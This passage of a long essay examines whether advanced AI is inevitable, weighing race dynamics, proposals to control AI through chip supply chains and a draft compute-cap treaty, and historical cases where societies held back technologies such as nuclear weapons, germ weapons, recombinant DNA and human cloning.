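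Drago thinks that people can choose the order in which technologies arrive. Speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones is usually called differential technology development. Governments subsidised wind and solar power before either could compete with coal, and the United States reached the Moon long before any market would have paid for the trip. These cases show that people can speed up a technology, but not that they can keep a powerful one from arriving. Drago argues that AI also arrived early because of choices like these. Google published the design behind today's language models when it could have kept it secret, wealthy donors funded OpenAI without expecting a return, and OpenAI released ChatGPT although most of its staff doubted that it would succeed. If he is right that such decisions brought strong AI decades closer, different decisions could have delayed it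 by decades.

A few people at a few moments may also matter far more than the founders' stream suggests. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov decided that a warning of incoming American missiles was a false alarm. If he had judged otherwise, a nuclear war might have ended organised research for a long time, and Bostrom's conjecture depends on research continuing. Petrov's decision gives us little evidence about whether people can steer research that does continue.

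*Water Above the Ocean*, a reply by a writer who is mostly a technological determinist, accepts that water tends to run downhill but points out that some ice has stayed frozen for more than a million years. It also argues that even an inevitable change can happen in better or worse ways. Britain's colonies were all going to become independent, the writer says, but Canada and Australia separated slowly and peacefully, while in India hundreds of thousands of people died and millions lost their homes. On this view, people may still have a great deal to decide about advanced AI even if they can't choose whether it comes.

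### "If I don't, someone else will"

According to Barnett and colleagues, the only real choice is whether to hasten full automation or "wait for others to initiate it in our absence". People in many trades reason this way. An engineer who dislikes a project may take the job anyway because she thinks somebody else would do the same work if she refused. Sometimes she is right. If a hundred equally good people have applied for one post, one withdrawal makes almost no difference.

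Leading AI researchers are harder to replace. According to Drago, Meta offered one of them a billion dollars and, when he refused, reportedly had to add another half a billion. A company would hardly pay that much for someone if a hundred others could do the same work. Merton, in his work on genius, similarly called an outstanding scientist "the functional equivalent of a considerable array of other scientists", meaning that others would eventually make the same discoveries, but it would take many of them.

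Someone who is easy to replace can still affect when a technology arrives. Suppose that each engineer who refuses to work on strong AI delays it by one day. If a thousand refuse and the delays add up, it arrives almost three years later. Each engineer could truthfully say that her own refusal would change very little, but if all thousand take the job for that reason, together they cause the earlier arrival that each thought she could not prevent.

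The argument also leaves out the most important question, whether full automation would be good. Whether or not it is inevitable, there is reason to hasten it if it would be good and to delay it if it would be harmful, just as there is reason to delay a death. Barnett and colleagues do argue that it would be good, and their medical argument depends on timing, because cures can help people alive today only if they come within those people's lifetimes. But *Water Above the Ocean* objects that they spend only a paragraph and a half on the benefits. In an earlier article that Drago quotes, Barnett guessed that wages had a one in three chance of falling below subsistence level within twenty years, and a two in three chance within a hundred. Mechanize answers that people could live on investments, government payments or charity.

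The fact that someone else would have done the same thing does not excuse an act. A man who steals an unlocked bicycle is a thief even if the next passer-by would have taken it. *Water Above the Ocean* makes this point about AI companies, whose founders should not pretend to be "innocent agents of gravity". By speeding up AI development, they leave everyone else less time to prepare.

### Whether the belief brings about the result

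*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) suggests that if strong AI becomes inevitable, it will largely be because enough powerful competitors believed that it was. A company that expects its rivals to build strong AI has a reason to build it first. When the rivals see the company hurrying, they expect it to build strong AI and have the same reason to hurry.

A small model shows when this can happen. Suppose that two companies would both prefer that nobody built strong AI, and give that outcome a score of 0. Each scores −1 if it builds alone, −4 if both build, and −10 if only its rival builds. If a company thinks the rival will build with probability *q*, its expected score is −1 − 3*q* from building and −10*q* from holding back, so building is the better choice once *q* is above one in seven. With the same scores, the outcome can change with the companies' beliefs alone. If they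 trust each other, both will hold back and score 0, but if each sees a one in five chance that the other will build, both will build and score −4.

The result depends on what the companies want. If each would gain from building alone, say by 5 points, it does better to build whether or not it believes its rival will, so the belief makes no difference. Mechanize's founders seem to be in this position, because they want full automation for its own sake. The belief matters most for people with doubts, who go ahead only because they think others will.

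Drago also accuses Mechanize of using the idea of inevitability to recruit. He adds that people who truly believed in it would not need to do anything, and compares the founders to Karl Marx, who called revolution a law of history and then wrote a pamphlet urging workers to start one. This second criticism is unfair, because the founders think that work can bring automation sooner, which gives them a reason to hire even if it would come without them. Marx's case is better evidence that such beliefs do not always fulfil themselves, since millions of people shared his confidence and the worldwide revolution never came. Fisher and Severini give a plausible account of how the belief could fulfil itself in the case of AI, but they do not measure how many decisions it has changed.

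### Whether strong AI is possible, and what forecasts can show

Belief and effort will not produce strong AI if it is impossible, or much harder than its builders think. Fisher and Severini divide those who expect it into a strong camp, which includes Kurzweil and treats it as certain, and a weak camp, which includes Bostrom and calls it likely. Some sceptics dispute the speed of progress, while others, like the philosopher Margaret Boden, doubt that anyone can usefully predict technology so far ahead. Searle and the philosopher Colin McGinn questioned whether a machine could have real intelligence, but their doubt does not affect strong AI if it is defined by performance.

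Forecasts of when strong AI will arrive often rely on surveys of experts. Bostrom used such surveys in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* to conclude that human-level machine intelligence would probably arrive by the middle of the century. Fisher and Severini object that the researchers who answer these surveys are likely to be those who already take the idea seriously. In one survey, only 31 per cent of the people approached replied, and about 68 per cent of the respondents came from conferences that the survey's creators had run. The experts may also have picked up their expectations from writers like Vinge and Kurzweil, in which case their answers don't independently support those writers' predictions. These problems make the estimated date less reliable, but they don't show that the true date is later.

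Other forecasts extend a trend. Kurzweil accepts that any single technology follows an S-curve, improving slowly, then quickly, and then levelling off. But he argues that each technology gives way to a better one, so progress as a whole keeps accelerating. Theodore Modis, whose data Kurzweil used, thinks that progress as a whole will level off too. In the middle of an S-curve, both views fit past data about equally well, so it is hard to tell from the data which is right. Modis has underestimated growth before. In 2005 he fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at around 72 per cent, but in the United States it has since reached about 92.

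Research may also be getting harder. Bloom and colleagues, whose findings Fisher and Severini report, estimated that research productivity halves about every thirteen years. At that rate, a field would have to double its effort every thirteen years to keep advancing at the same pace. The second premise of the argument for inevitability, that the effort will continue, would then not be enough for steady progress. The effort would have to keep growing, unless AI could do more and more of the research.

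The economist Daron Acemoglu doubted in 2024 that AI would soon do this. He argued that models which learn by copying people will not outperform them, and he declined to forecast more than ten years ahead. Developers can partly get around this limit by rewarding models for answers that a computer can check, but that method is harder to use for work such as management, where people may disagree for years about whether a decision was good.

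## The view that advanced AI can be stopped at its hardware

The leading AI companies' methods, including rewarding a model for answers that a computer can check, take an enormous amount of computing. Some critics of inevitability start from this fact. They accept that nobody can find every researcher or take back a published idea, but they point out that a frontier model also needs advanced chips, which very few companies can make.

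### From the lithography machine to the data centre

A chip factory projects a pattern of light onto a coated silicon wafer and etches the pattern into it, layer after layer. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes lithography machines that use it. According to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), these machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so a country that lost access to them could not quickly build its own.

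Few companies can run a factory that uses such machines. The largest is TSMC in Taiwan, which makes chips that other companies design. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, put its share of the most advanced processors for AI chips at around 90 per cent. Most AI chips came from versions of a single TSMC process, which probably only two or three plants could run. The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, which sits in the same package and feeds it data fast enough. Two or three companies dominate the supply of this memory.

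The finished product is an accelerator, a chip that performs many multiplications at once. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them. Using figures from 2021 to 2023, Sastry and colleagues put its share of the market for data-centre graphics processors, the main kind of accelerator, at over 90 per cent. In late 2025 Scher and colleagues still attributed "the vast majority" of AI chips to Nvidia.

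Somebody then has to put tens of thousands of these chips in one place and connect, cool and power them. Amazon, Microsoft and Google own most of the data centres outside China that can train large models, and they rent much of the capacity to others. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres worldwide had a capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023. They also counted only tens of organisations developing frontier AI, though that is far more than Borretti's two.

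Controlling one step of this chain is enough to block it, and anyone trying to get around the block has to replace every step the blocker controls. A country could design a good accelerator and still have no factory able to make it, or build the factory and have no EUV machine to put in it.

### Four properties of compute

Sastry and colleagues explained why these facts matter for policy. They argued that four properties make compute easier to govern than the other things a developer needs, which are data, algorithms and skilled people. The nineteen authors, some of them then at OpenAI, disagreed about which controls would be desirable, and they did not call for a halt to AI.

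Compute is detectable, because a large cluster of AI chips fills an industrial building and uses as much electricity as tens of thousands of homes. It is also excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, for example by unplugging it. By contrast, anyone can easily copy a published algorithm, and the American government failed in the 1970s when it tried to restrict the RSA encryption method. Compute is quantifiable too, because an inspector can count chips and look up how many operations each performs per second, but has no comparable way to measure the talent of a research team. Finally, compute comes from a small number of suppliers.

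These properties apply to the machines and much less to what people do with them. A satellite photograph may show a data centre without showing whether the chips inside are training a new model, running an old one or forecasting the weather. To find out, an inspector needs the owner's records or access to the building. The properties also apply mainly to training, because anyone who has a copy of a finished model can run it on far fewer chips than its developer needed to train it.

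Some of this has changed since February 2024. Clusters have grown, which makes the largest ones easier to find. Sastry and colleagues gave the example of an Amazon supercomputer with 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, while Scher and colleagues wrote about data centres with more than 100,000. But Sastry and colleagues had warned that American limits on chip exports would give China a stronger reason to build its own supply chain, and by late 2025 Scher and colleagues reported that an emerging Chinese supply chain was producing "some notable AI chips". The United States also gave up one way of seeing what developers do in January 2025, when President Trump revoked an October 2023 executive order that made companies report their large computing clusters to the government.

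### The size of one training run

Suppose a developer plans a training run of 5 × 10^26 operations, which is 25 times the estimate for GPT-4 that Sastry and colleagues used. They reported that the compute in the largest runs had been doubling about every six months. At that rate, the largest runs would have reached this size around 2025.

An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second. Chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data from one another, so this estimate assumes that each averages 40 per cent of its full speed, or 4 × 10^14 operations a second. There are 8.64 million seconds in 100 days, so one chip would complete about 3.5 × 10^21 operations in that time. The developer would need about 145,000 chips to finish in the same period. At the 2025 price of roughly $500,000 for sixteen, they would cost about $4.5 billion.

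A standard unit with eight of these chips uses 10.2 kilowatts, so 145,000 chips use about 185 megawatts. Networking, storage and cooling would bring the total to 200 megawatts or more, enough for well over 100,000 American homes. A company could not hide a purchase, a building and a power connection on that scale from its own government. A government might find it easier to hide a site of its own, perhaps underground, though Sastry and colleagues knew of nobody who had built an AI supercomputer underground.

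A developer could also use fewer chips and wait longer. The table uses the same assumptions about speed and power and leaves out cooling and networking. The last column gives Scher and colleagues' judgement of how hard a cluster would be to locate.

| H100 chips | Power for the chips | Time for 5 × 10^26 operations | Time for 10^24 operations | Finding the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 145,000 | 185 megawatts | 100 days | 5 hours | Easy |
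| 10,000 | 13 megawatts | 4 years | 3 days | Probably easy |
| 1,000 | 1.3 megawatts | 40 years | 1 month | Unclear |
| 100 | 0.13 megawatts | 400 years | 10 months | Increasingly difficult |

A developer who wanted a frontier model within a few years would need a cluster that intelligence services could probably find, unless the developer could split the work among many smaller sites. But a secret cluster of 1,000 chips could perform 10^24 operations in a month. If a training run of that size could produce a dangerous system, inspectors would have to find far smaller installations and would be much less likely to succeed.

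### A draft treaty

In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti and Wasil (2023) drafted an early version of an agreement based on these ideas, borrowing principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. They wanted member states to review the cap at least once a year, because better algorithms reduce the compute that a given model requires (*International Agreements on AI Safety*, 2025). The most detailed draft is by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. They want to prevent superintelligence until people know how to build it safely, which they think could take decades.

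Their draft limits compute because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before it is trained. It bans any training run above 10^24 operations, one five-hundredth of the run in the example above. Several existing models were trained with more than that, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10^24. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations need approval, and smaller ones do not. People could keep using existing models, including the open-weight ones that nobody can recall, but could not use more than 10^23 operations to train them further.

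A university that wanted to train a model with 5 × 10^22 operations would first have to report the run and submit its code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would check that the code used only methods on an approved list, and both would have to approve the run in writing. They could ask for copies of the model during training, and officials could halt the run if the model showed worrying abilities.

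To make evasion difficult, the draft would also require each country, within 120 days, to move every cluster with more computing power than sixteen H100s into a declared site and register the location and serial numbers of the chips. The country would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Scher and colleagues chose sixteen because few individuals own that many, and because they estimate that sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 operations but two years to reach 10^24. They admit that clusters near this limit would be hard to find.

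Inspectors at the declared sites could check what the chips were doing by using cameras and measuring power use and network traffic. A simple safeguard would be to connect the chips with slow cables. With 2025 methods, training a model requires much faster connections than running one, so the owner could still offer a chatbot but could not train its successor. If inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre, and a factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

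The United States and China would lead the coalition and would at first be the only members of its Executive Council. Their own intelligence services would do much of the monitoring, since neither country would rely on the other's word. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the chips, could declare itself bound without signing, as it already does with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries outside the agreement normally could not buy AI chips or the equipment to make them. MIRI argues that a coalition that controls advanced chips, factories and cloud services could restrain the countries that refuse to join. Under the draft, the coalition could respond to a state that kept pursuing superintelligence with sanctions and, as a last resort, "drastic actions" in self-defence.

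The draft is weakest on its most important task, which is detecting hidden sites. A member that suspects another of hiding one can request a challenge inspection, and the accused country has 24 hours to let inspectors in. But the Executive Council has to approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of its own territory. A refusal would look suspicious, and a whistleblower might supply evidence, since the draft offers informants asylum. Still, the other country would have to decide how to respond without having inspected the site.

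Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that their plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, and repeated this in the version published in July 2026. In both versions they say the political will does not exist.

### Why the same people would ban some research

Limits on compute lose their effect if developers learn to build equally capable AI with less of it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. If that continued, a run at the treaty's limit would match the ability achieved by the run of 5 × 10^26 operations in less than six years. If a ban on research slowed the improvement to 20 per cent a year, reaching that level would take about 34 years.

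Progress may also come in jumps. The transformer, Google's 2017 design for language models, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven. Another such discovery could suddenly make the limit too high. A kind of AI that hardly needs specialised chips, like the one Goertzel is trying to build, would get around the hardware controls altogether.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, therefore want to stop research on more powerful and efficient algorithms as well. On the book's website, *Why a research ban?* describes better algorithms and better hardware as "two horses drawing the same cart off a cliff". They concede that no law can stop a scientist from thinking at home, and that some might form an underground network. But they guess that a ban on publishing new algorithms would deter 99.9 per cent of people and nearly all companies,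 and they would leave the rest to the police and intelligence agencies. Researchers who carried on would also have far less money.

The draft treaty puts this into practice by restricting research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, training spread over many sites, more efficient AI chips and better ways of making them. It allows work on specific uses such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars. Governments would interview researchers, track where they worked, and place auditors in organisations whose work came close to the restricted research.

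How well this could work depends on how many people governments would have to watch. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred are critical to frontier work. The head of one of Amazon's AI laboratories said he would trust fewer than 150 people to develop a frontier model with a very large budget. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions have at least basic technical knowledge. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the 99.9 per cent, about five of the 5,000 technical staff would carry on, but so would several thousand of the millions with basic knowledge.

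Governments have had mixed results with such controls. After the Soviet Union collapsed, an international centre paid its nuclear scientists to do peaceful work so that they would not sell their skills. American law has treated some knowledge about atomic weapons as secret from the moment anybody discovers it, even in a private laboratory. However, an attempt to restrict RSA encryption failed. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that such precedents show that governments can adopt a measure, but do not guarantee that it will work.

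The research ban also weakens the case for controlling hardware, which began with the observation that chips are easier to control than ideas. The strongest version of that case requires governments to control ideas too, so Kurzweil's objection that banned work would continue underground applies again. But the ban would not have to stop everyone. If it slowed progress enough, the limits on compute could stay effective for decades, and most of the discoveries that threaten those limits have so far come from well-funded people working legally.

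### Borretti's question

Borretti asks in *On Inevitability*, "How can the inevitable be so centralized?" He contrasts the present industry with the old idea that a lone genius might find the right algorithm and run a superintelligence on a laptop. His case would be much harder to make if AI worked that way. He also compares AI with nuclear weapons. Indonesia, Sweden and Switzerland once wanted the bomb, and North Korea built it despite being one of the poorest countries in the world, whereas only the United States and China are seriously competing at the frontier of AI. In the 1960s there was better evidence that nuclear weapons would spread to every country able to build them than there is now that superintelligence is inevitable, yet the weapons did not spread that far.

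This is a good answer to the claim that nobody *could* stop the work, because the real supply chain is much more like a hundred groups that all need the same chip than a hundred independent workshops.

The hardware argument is a weaker answer to the claim that nobody *will* stop advanced AI. The Manhattan Project was more centralised than today's AI industry, and its leaders carried on after their original reason had gone. A chokepoint also gives power only over those who depend on it. Small countries cannot withhold chips from the United States as it can from them, and frontier AI is concentrated in the two states that others would find hardest to compel. Borretti adds that AI companies have little political power to resist regulation, but he gives no evidence. These companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars, which benefits workers, contractors and shareholders whose interests politicians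 are likely to consider.

Centralisation can also be temporary. Borretti describes the industry as he saw it in August 2026. A defender of inevitability can accept his argument and reply that the chance to stop AI will pass once the necessary hardware becomes cheap and common.

### The cost to liberty

People do most of their work, shopping and private correspondence through computers, so a government that could inspect all computing could inspect most of their lives. Sastry and colleagues take this danger seriously, and they also worry that reports to a regulator could leak trade secrets and that requiring permission would slow an industry that has grown quickly because people rarely needed permission.

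Their main safeguard is to exempt ordinary computers. They estimate that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1 per cent of high-end chips produced in 2022, and about one in 400,000 of all chips. A rule covering only large clusters of these chips would not affect anyone's phone or laptop. It could also require cloud companies to check the identity only of customers who rent enormous amounts of compute, much as banks check theirs. Yudkowsky and Soares use the same fact in *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?* to argue that a ban adopted now would intrude on the average person no more than controls on nuclear weapons technology do.

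This is a reasonable answer for the hardware controls, but not for the research ban, which restricts what people may say and teach. The draft treaty forbids members to assist prohibited research in ways that include "teaching" and "publishing", and a footnote suggests that states might treat the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity. In the United States, such rules would face challenges under the constitutional protection of free speech. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from revealing how a hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. The ban on better ways to make AI chips could also hold back other products, such as smartphone processors, which are made with some of the same processes.

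The two kinds of restriction also depend on each other. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that if research continues, people may be able to do serious AI development on a laptop within ten years. Governments that wanted to prevent superintelligence would then have to monitor ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues call "certainly not morally desirable" and perhaps impossible. On their account, restricting a few thousand researchers now would spare everyone else much worse surveillance later. Someone who doubts that superintelligence is near, or that it would be so dangerous, has little reason to accept those restrictions.

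### Who would control the chips

Even a system that left private citizens alone would give great power to whoever controlled it. Sastry and colleagues discuss chips that stop working unless a regulator keeps renewing a digital licence. Hackers might gain control of the licensing system, or a government might use it against its opponents. The researchers suggest requiring several parties to approve a large training run, as some nuclear weapons require more than one person to unlock them. This would prevent any party from acting alone, but each could also block useful work.

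The draft treaty shows how much power controlling AI hardware might involve. Its Executive Council could limit the world's yearly production of AI chips and would decide which countries could buy the equipment to make them. Unless the Council admitted new members, India, Brazil and all of Europe would depend on the United States and China for access to a technology they may need for their hospitals and armies.

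Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse. They argue that if a company builds a superintelligence that does what its owners want, "perhaps 1-10 individuals" could end up with more power than any government. Yudkowsky and Soares add that their ban would apply to governments too, so no state could keep the technology for itself. Both replies assume that, without the treaty, somebody would build superintelligence. If nobody can build it for the next fifty years, the treaty would concentrate power without preventing anything.

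Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* responds to the same fear of one country gaining too much power, but does not propose stopping development. It proposes a single international project with a monopoly on developing AGI, modelled on Intelsat, the organisation through which many countries jointly ran communications satellites. The project is meant to keep the leading country from becoming a dictatorship. Sastry and colleagues discuss a similar project and warn that, at worst, an oppressive government could take it over.

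Some of this power already exists without a treaty. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to dozens of countries, and those countries have no vote on the rules. Under the draft treaty, China would gain a veto over such decisions and the right to send inspectors into American data centres.

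## The view that societies can refuse a technology

Governments would use a chokepoint in the chip supply only if they wanted to stop advanced AI. Opponents of inevitability look to history for evidence that societies sometimes turn down a technology they could have had. Katja Grace co-founded AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop. Her *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) objected to the common assumption that holding back a technology would be radical and unheard of.

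People never build most of the machines they could, because most would be useless. Grace's more interesting examples are technologies that would have made money or saved lives. The US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a common bacterium, from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Worries about safety or ethics also slowed genetically modified food, fracking and nuclear power.

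Progress can be slow even when nobody objects to it. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939. In 1930 alone, about 300,000 Americans died of bacterial illnesses. Grace concludes that economic forces are weaker than people think. The delay counts against the view of Barnett and colleagues that inventions follow quickly once their prerequisites are in place. But nobody was trying to hold penicillin back, so the case is weak evidence about whether people can refuse a technology on purpose.

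Grace also makes an argument about AI that doesn't depend on historical examples. If a superintelligence would probably destroy the world, its builders would lose by building it, so they would have no more economic incentive to build it than to build a useless machine. This argument works only if the builders believe they would lose. She grants that they may be wrong about the danger, or may expect to benefit for some time before the harm comes.

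### What people gave up

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to others or ethical objections. A company that drops a product because nobody buys it does not count. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* listed three cases the group had investigated by October 2023. These included geoengineering, which here means spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet, and challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to find out sooner whether a vaccine works.

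| Technology | Estimated value given up | Held back since | What held it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | 1974 | Scientists and environmental groups opposed the necessary experiments |
| Nuclear power | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | 1964 in the United States, 1987 in Italy, 2011 in Germany | Political decisions, and local protests that grew into national movements |
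| Vaccine challenge trials | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives in the COVID-19 pandemic | 1974 | Ethics boards |

In *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, Rick Korzekwa (2023) drew lessons from these cases, which his colleague Jeffrey Heninger had researched. Korzekwa thinks social norms explain much of the refusal, especially where regulators could enforce them. Regulators have good reason to refuse, because the public blames them for approving something that goes wrong but gives them little credit for approving something that goes well.

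Norms can also collapse quickly. Climate scientists avoided research on geoengineering for decades, until the influential chemist Paul Crutzen published a paper on it in 2006. Within two years the number of papers on the subject had grown more than twentyfold.

Limits on the use of a technology can slow its development too. Until about 1970, each doubling of the world's nuclear capacity cut the cost of a new plant by the same percentage. After that, opposition and regulation raised costs in the United States. Companies built fewer plants, so engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply. Nuclear power stayed expensive, which made it easier to give up.

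Korzekwa mainly questions who could have collected the value in the table. If a challenge trial had brought a COVID-19 vaccine forward by a month, the people whose lives it saved would have gained far more than the manufacturer, so the manufacturer resisted a temptation much smaller than the total value. AI companies expect to be paid for what they sell, and Korzekwa thinks the value of AI will be easier to collect than that of geoengineering or nuclear power. The sums in the table are therefore poor evidence that companies would resist a temptation as large as AI.

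### Nuclear weapons

Governments clearly wanted nuclear weapons. President Kennedy predicted that about 25 countries would have them by the 1970s (Taipei Times, 2025). But SIPRI (2026), a Stockholm institute that tracks the world's weapons, counts nine nuclear-armed states, with an estimated 12,187 warheads in January 2026.

Philipp Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, found that 31 countries had at least explored building nuclear weapons. Sixteen of them launched a weapons programme according to one summary of the paper, and seventeen according to the Belfer Center's summary. Ten acquired weapons, and one of them, South Africa, built six bombs and then dismantled them around 1990.

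Many governments could have gone further than they did. To make a bomb, a country needs either highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which it separates from used reactor fuel by reprocessing. *Almost nuclear* (Fuhrmann and Tkach, 2015) counted 31 countries with the capacity to build nuclear weapons between 1939 and 2012. Bleek's count is also 31, but it measures something different. *Hedging Our Bets* (Whitlark and Mehta, 2019) counted 32 that had at some time been able to enrich uranium or reprocess plutonium. Argentina, Brazil, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan all enrich uranium today with no intention of building a bomb, according to RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore.

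Each government decided for itself whether to start a nuclear weapons programme, but the superpowers could make success much harder. Eliza Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, describes a market with suppliers of nuclear technology, buyers, and "thwarters" who try to prevent the sale. In her account, the United States and the Soviet Union blocked one route to the bomb. The Foreign Policy Association (2026) instead describes the nonproliferation system as voluntary self-restriction, which countries keep up because they feel safer with it. Both accounts can be true of different countries, so restraint could end either because countries stopped feeling safe or because the superpowers stopped cooperating to enforce it.

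The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 alone explains less of the limited spread of nuclear weapons than people may assume. It now has 191 members, according to a Taipei Times article (2024), but France, China and several other countries with weapons programmes, including Argentina, Brazil and South Africa, at first declined to join. Bunk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* compares the early treaty to a white picket fence. Anders Sandberg's chapter *Differential Technology Development* also attributes the limited spread to political pressure more than to law.

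Inspectors can see much of the work on nuclear weapons because it requires special materials and large plants. They can measure a country's uranium and estimate its "breakout time", which is how long it would need to produce 25 kilograms of uranium-235 at 90 per cent enrichment. But the visibility of this work can change, and Stephen Herzog (2025) describes a competition between technologies for hiding nuclear programmes and technologies for detecting them.

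The bomb has two weaknesses as a precedent for AI. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) objects that AI development is spread across tens of firms and countries, which makes its risks much harder to reduce, although the last section showed that these firms share a few suppliers. More importantly, governments limited the spread of the bomb only after it had been built. If even one strong AI would be dangerous, a policy that limited it to nine owners would have failed.

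### Biological weapons

Governments tried to abolish germ weapons through the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. It forbids members to develop, produce or stockpile such weapons, but it created no inspectorate to check that they comply.

The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly enlarged its biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise and employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. In 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that it had existed.

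Outsiders had trouble detecting work on germ weapons because the equipment that grows microbes for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon. Each government decided for itself whether to give up these weapons, and a government that broke its promise faced no inspection. Governments also differed in how much they wanted them. The United States lost little by giving up germ weapons in 1969 because it already had nuclear weapons to deter its enemies. Soviet planners also had nuclear weapons but still wanted germ weapons.

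The convention therefore failed to stop one of the world's two most powerful states. Korzekwa calls the Soviet programme the best example he can think of that governments will do widely condemned things if they expect to get away with it. Sandberg nevertheless thinks the strong taboo has reduced the spread of biological weapons, "at least for now". He says the ban on chemical weapons, by contrast, has a fairly effective enforcement organisation. Some states have acquired and used chemical weapons anyway, but he thinks such weapons would be far more common without the ban.

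### Recombinant DNA and mirror life

Scientists have sometimes stopped research before any government told them to. In the early 1970s, biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by cutting DNA from one organism and joining it to DNA from another. Some feared that adding the wrong gene to a harmless gut bacterium might make it cause disease. In July 1974, Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and no one is known to have defied the request.

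The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975, about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions that matched the risk, but that the most dangerous experiments should wait. The National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, turned these principles into rules for its grant holders in 1976. It relaxed the rules over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen. Bacteria were producing human insulin by 1978, and American patients could buy it from 1982.

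Few laboratories had the necessary skills in 1974, and their leaders knew one another. They depended on the same public funders and wanted to publish their findings, which made secret work unattractive. Scientific demand was strong, but there was little commercial demand yet. Dave Karpf, in *The myth of technological inevitability*, repeats a story about a 1984 dinner where Berg asked the investors who had backed the biotechnology company Genentech where they had been in the 1950s and 1960s, when the basic science needed money. A call for a pause might have been less successful if companies had already been racing to sell insulin.

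Asilomar is good evidence that a whole field can stop for a while. The scientists meant to resume once they had agreed on precautions, so it is no evidence that a field would stop for good.

Some biologists have recently asked for a much longer stop. The proteins in living things consist almost entirely of "left-handed" amino acids, while DNA contains "right-handed" sugars. A mirror bacterium would have both reversed. Immune systems, viruses and predators might fail to recognise it, so it might spread through people, animals and plants with little to check it. In December 2024, Kate Adamala and 37 other scientists published *Confronting risks of mirror life* in *Science*. They recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence showed that it would be safe, and that funders make clear they would not support such work. Adamala had been working towards a mirror cell herself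 and gave up that work.

Scientists continued the discussion at several meetings in 2025, including one at the Institut Pasteur in Paris. One difficulty was deciding which research to restrict. Mirror versions of single molecules might make good drugs, because the body breaks them down slowly, but better methods for making them could also make it easier to build a mirror cell.

This restraint came unusually early. The authors thought a mirror bacterium was at least ten years away, few laboratories could contribute to one, and nobody had built a business on the idea. For the same reasons, the restraint has not yet been tested much, as nobody could have built the organism by 2024.

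### Human cloning and edited babies

In 1996, researchers at the Roslin Institute in Scotland cloned a sheep, Dolly, after 277 tries. President Clinton stopped federal funding for human cloning research, and governments around the world took similar steps. Karpf studied the back issues of the technology magazine WIRED and found that it repeatedly called human cloning inevitable between 1997 and 2002. In 1998 it printed an essay by Richard Seed, a physicist who had announced that he would clone a person before any law could stop him. Seed wrote, "If I don't do it, someone else will." A cover story in February 2001 predicted that somebody would clone a human within a year. The head of a company that claimed the patent on part of the method called it "too bloody easy", but his company closed after losing a patent dispute in 2003.

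A quarter of a century later, nobody has shown that they have cloned a human being. Karpf thinks the forecasters imagined a lone genius who breaks the rules, when real research takes a team, a laboratory, years of funding and other scientists to check the results. A university team that cloned a child in secret would have had to lie to its ethics board for years. If anyone had found out, its members would have lost their jobs and probably their careers. Private investors were unlikely to replace the missing public money, because they prefer projects whose science already works.

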